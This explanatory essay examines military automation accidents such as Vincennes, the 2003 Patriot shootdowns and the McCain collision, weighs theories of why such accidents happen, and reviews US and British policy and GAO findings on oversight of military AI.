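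According to Ding, late feedback leads to confusing screens, to hazards that nobody discovers because designers don't know how crews will use the equipment, and to known faults that nobody fixes. Aegis is an example of a system with confusing screens. Its engineers sent the Navy a requirements document and got only one meeting of a few hours in response, according to Matt Jaffe, the engineer who had asked for a climb indicator. The Patriot at Dhahran is an example of an undiscovered hazard, because its developers did not expect anyone to run it for 100 hours.

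Before the 2003 war, testers found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that later killed the Tornado's crew. The Army neither had the fault corrected nor covered it in operator training.

On the destroyer McCain, sailors regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The Navy had modernised the steering system without consulting its own human factors experts. It surveyed crews only after the ship's collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

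For contrast, Ding describes the August 2021 airlift from Kabul, in which the US military directed 2,627 flights. The Air Force scheduled them with software from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit, which works in short cycles with frequent user feedback. The number of flights overloaded the program and caused outages. Within 12 hours, the developers had made several repairs, which they tested on a separate copy of the program while liaison officers told them what users needed.

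The airlift shows that close contact with users can speed up repairs, but it is weak evidence about accidents. It was a single 17-day operation, and a scheduling error is less likely to kill someone than a misidentified aircraft. The other three cases were all accidents, so they can't show how often waterfall software causes them. If 9 in 10 military systems of the period were built that way, there would be a 73 percent chance that three randomly chosen accidents all involved such systems, even if the method had no effect on safety. The details of each case are more persuasive, especially for the Patriot, where people knew about the fault and left it in place.

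### Tight coupling and disciplined organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some accidents are unavoidable. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, one problem leads to the next before people can intervene. Perrow called the results "normal accidents". In his view, such a system needs strict central control because trouble spreads quickly, but it also needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, and an organisation can't fully provide both.

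Researchers who study high reliability organisations are more optimistic. They point to groups such as the crews of nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, who have run dangerous equipment for years with few accidents. These groups defer to whoever knows most about a problem, whatever their rank, and study small failures before they become large ones.

All three explanations have something to work with in every case:

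| Accident | Late user feedback | Complexity and tight coupling | Weak training or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | No climb indicator, despite an engineer's request | A computer changed the airliner's track number, and another ship reused the old one | An officer had learned a key job only on board |
| Patriot losses, 2003 | Known identification faults | Nearby radars could create false missile tracks | Crews trained to trust the system |
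| McCain, 2017 | No consultation with human factors experts | Each throttle could be at a different station | Sailors qualified without showing they could transfer control |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Weeks of IFF faults without a proper repair | Watch change, helicopter landing and data link trouble within hours | Little practice with the group |

This makes it difficult to choose between the explanations by looking at accidents alone. It's more useful to ask what each one gets wrong.

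Normal accident theory best fits the Patriot's shootdown of the Navy F/A-18. When several Patriot radars near each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track, and Ding accepts that designers would have struggled to foresee this. The theory fits the Tornado shootdown less well, since testers had already found the fault. It also doesn't explain a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, causing no casualties. Many pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars often locked on to them. In its strongest form, the theory is also hard to disprove, because any accident seems to confirm it and a long safe period can be attributed to luck.

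The Gettysburg case best supports the high reliability view, because better-prepared ships seem to have coped with the same IFF problem. But on McCain, departing from normal procedure made things worse, although researchers usually count the freedom to do so as a strength of reliable organisations. The captain had got used to running the steering in backup manual mode, partly because he had not understood some automated functions during sea trials, and this removed the safeguard against accidental transfers.

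Ding's theory is the most useful of the three for deciding what to buy, because it identifies faults that someone can remove before a crew has to cope with them. It is less useful for a captain who has to go to sea next week with the equipment as it is. It also doesn't settle how often to update software. Frequent updates help the users of a single program, but on a console with five programs they also mean that crews work with more untested combinations. Ding himself doubts that continuous updating suits systems such as nuclear command and control.

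### How the Army and Navy used similar automation

Patriot and Aegis can both identify aircraft automatically, recommend a target for the crew to engage, or fire unless someone stops them. Kahn and colleagues compared how the Army and Navy managed these functions:

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automation settings | Default was automatic engagement, according to guidance from 2002 | Crews can activate separate rules for IFF queries, identification, removing false tracks and firing |
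| Training | "Rote drills", according to critics | Sailors learn that equipment such as IFF can fail |
| Authority | Operators tended to accept the system's classification | Several qualified sailors help to identify a contact, even with automation on |

The Army had reasons for its approach, since a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide and the Patriot had a good reputation after the 1991 war. But in some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong track before it fired. If a crew approves everything the system recommends, semi-automatic mode works in practice like automatic mode.

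The Navy's preference for human judgment did not prevent the Vincennes shootdown, in which the crew erred even though its equipment gave correct information. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is fail-safe and recommend that organisations review their policies as the technology changes.

Training people to doubt a machine doesn't tell them what to do next, as a 1991 Navy training manual shows. The manual warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that didn't respond. But if time was short, crews had to assume that the contact was an enemy. A crew could follow both instructions and still shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

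The comparison can't show which approach is safer. Patriot crews and ship crews face different threats, and the accidents happened 15 years apart and involved different software. Nobody has published how many times each service correctly held fire. The manual came out three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it isn't good evidence of how that crew trained. Gettysburg fired on the two fighters a month after the comparison was published, and investigators criticised members of its crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, the fault the comparison associates with the Army.

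### Human systems integration and the design standard

Human systems integration is the part of engineering and procurement that fits equipment to the people who will use it. A Pentagon instruction issued in 2022 requires acquisition programs to plan for it from early on. It covers the number of people, their skills and training, the design of controls and displays, safety, living conditions and survival in combat. Programs are meant to consider these together. If a navy wants to cut a crew from six to four, for example, the program should show that four people can handle the workload before it fixes the design of the consoles.

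The main US reference for equipment design is the standard MIL-STD-1472. It gives criteria for the size and spacing of controls, the readability of displays, warning signals and software interfaces. For example, designers have to protect controls against accidental operation and make urgent warnings easy to tell from minor ones. Contractors have to follow the standard if their contract requires it, and a program can adapt it to its needs.

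Having a standard doesn't ensure that anyone applies it. Ding reports that McCain's touch-screen throttles conflicted with Defense Department standards and with the principles of the Navy's own human factors team. A standard for individual products also can't determine how much total work an operator should have. For example, two consoles may each have clear, well-ranked alarms that go off in the same second.

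One remedy would be to give a single office responsibility for each operator's post and the power to delay an update. Before a ship sailed, the office would test a normal watch team on the exact software versions aboard, with every system running and at least one failing without warning. Testing would take time and sometimes delay a useful correction, so the office would need a faster process for urgent fixes.

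GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that the Pentagon require officials to systematically collect lessons from AI purchases, and the Pentagon agreed. Without such a requirement, one program may spend money discovering a problem that another has already solved.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Interfaces must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. In September 2026, Military Times still cited the 2023 version as the department's policy.

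These requirements are sensible, but they apply only to weapons. The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, including functions that find, track or rank targets for an operator. It therefore covers an air defence system that recommends a target, even if a person has to fire. But it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so on a plain reading it doesn't cover a separate program that recommends a building to a targeting cell, though it may cover the guided bomb that an aircraft then drops on the building.

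The law of war still governs any strike planned with such software, and the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy covers the software's design and monitoring. That policy rests on ethical principles from 2020 and a memo from 2021. Alissa Czyz, who directed a recent GAO review of the policy, told NPR that the department had signalled people should follow the memo but had not made it a department instruction (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). A program like Maven can therefore influence thousands of strikes under weaker design rules than those for a single missile launcher.

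### The case for speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports that the strategy puts the department on a wartime footing, sets new development timelines and calls for an "AI first" force. The strategy also calls for programs to measure how new AI contributes to the mission, and it redefines responsible AI to mean, in part, models without usage policies that could limit lawful military uses.

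There are good reasons to deliver software quickly. Rival countries are investing heavily in military AI, and a navy that waits for perfect software may have to fight with something worse. Delays in fixing software can also kill people. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after the Scud hit. A department that can deliver a repair in hours, as Kessel Run did, is safer than one that needs ten days.

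However, that argument supports faster repairs more than it supports shorter tests or fewer testers. A deadline for putting a new model into service doesn't measure repair speed or testing. The strategy would be easier to defend on safety grounds if the department also published how quickly it fixes faults that operators report.

### What the approval button proves

In September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. She said testing should include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt the system and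 whether investigators can trace a decision afterwards.

Mysyshyn's testimony was an argument rather than a new measurement, but it is consistent with research on attention and automated advice. The number of approvals is also a poor measure of control. An operator who approves 995 of 1,000 recommendations may be checking them very well if five were wrong, or barely checking them if 100 were. Planting known errors in training would show how well the operator checks.

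Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the commission that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongly targeting civilians. She proposed that the Pentagon disclose in its annual report on civilian casualties whether AI was involved. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wanted the Pentagon to check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. He also warned against blaming AI for every problem, since it can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images.

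The offices that would do this work have shrunk. A May 2026 review by the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's program to reduce civilian harm had lost staff or had them reassigned, Military Times reported. Funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run a center for civilian protection. After Minab, Palantir reportedly added tools for questioning old intelligence, but without data on harm the department will struggle to find out whether the tools work.

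### GAO's findings on responsible AI

In 2022, the Pentagon set out 64 lines of effort to put its Responsible AI policy into practice. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that GAO found 29 of them still incomplete in April 2026. The division that leads the work had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council that brings together different parts of the department to discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

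According to GAO, the department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. That is 126 for each of the division's three staff members, or about 38 each if all ten posts were filled. The policy leaves most of the work to the services and agencies, so these ratios reflect the division's small size rather than each person's workload. Four of the services and agencies told GAO that closer collaboration would have helped with problems they faced while the council wasn't meeting.

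GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including some for identifying targets. KJZZ reported these answers:

- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI policy.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

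The first answer is not necessarily bad news, because a team that reports no risks may not have looked for them. Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the policy, and some were at an early stage. Ten projects are also too few to represent the whole department. The uncertainty about monitoring is still a concern, because operators need someone to tell them when a model's accuracy falls.

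The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but its record on similar promises is mixed. GAO had earlier asked it to define and identify its AI workforce. In August 2024, the Pentagon planned to finish assigning codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money. A year later, it had given GAO no further information.

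GAO examined staffing and policy rather than accidents, so its findings do not show that any particular weapon is unsafe. But they suggest that the problem is not a lack of principles. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

### The British approach

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a policy in November 2024, JSP 936, that covers AI systems across defence from planning to retirement. Its scope is broader than that of US Directive 3000.09 because it includes software that only supports decisions. It also requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, so a commander with doubts about a targeting program should be able to find out who answers for it.

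The British policy is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents accidents. It also covers only AI, not every system an operator uses. A radar, an IFF set and an old data link may contain no AI, so the officer responsible for a ship's AI may have no say over them, even though one operator may have to monitor them all at once.
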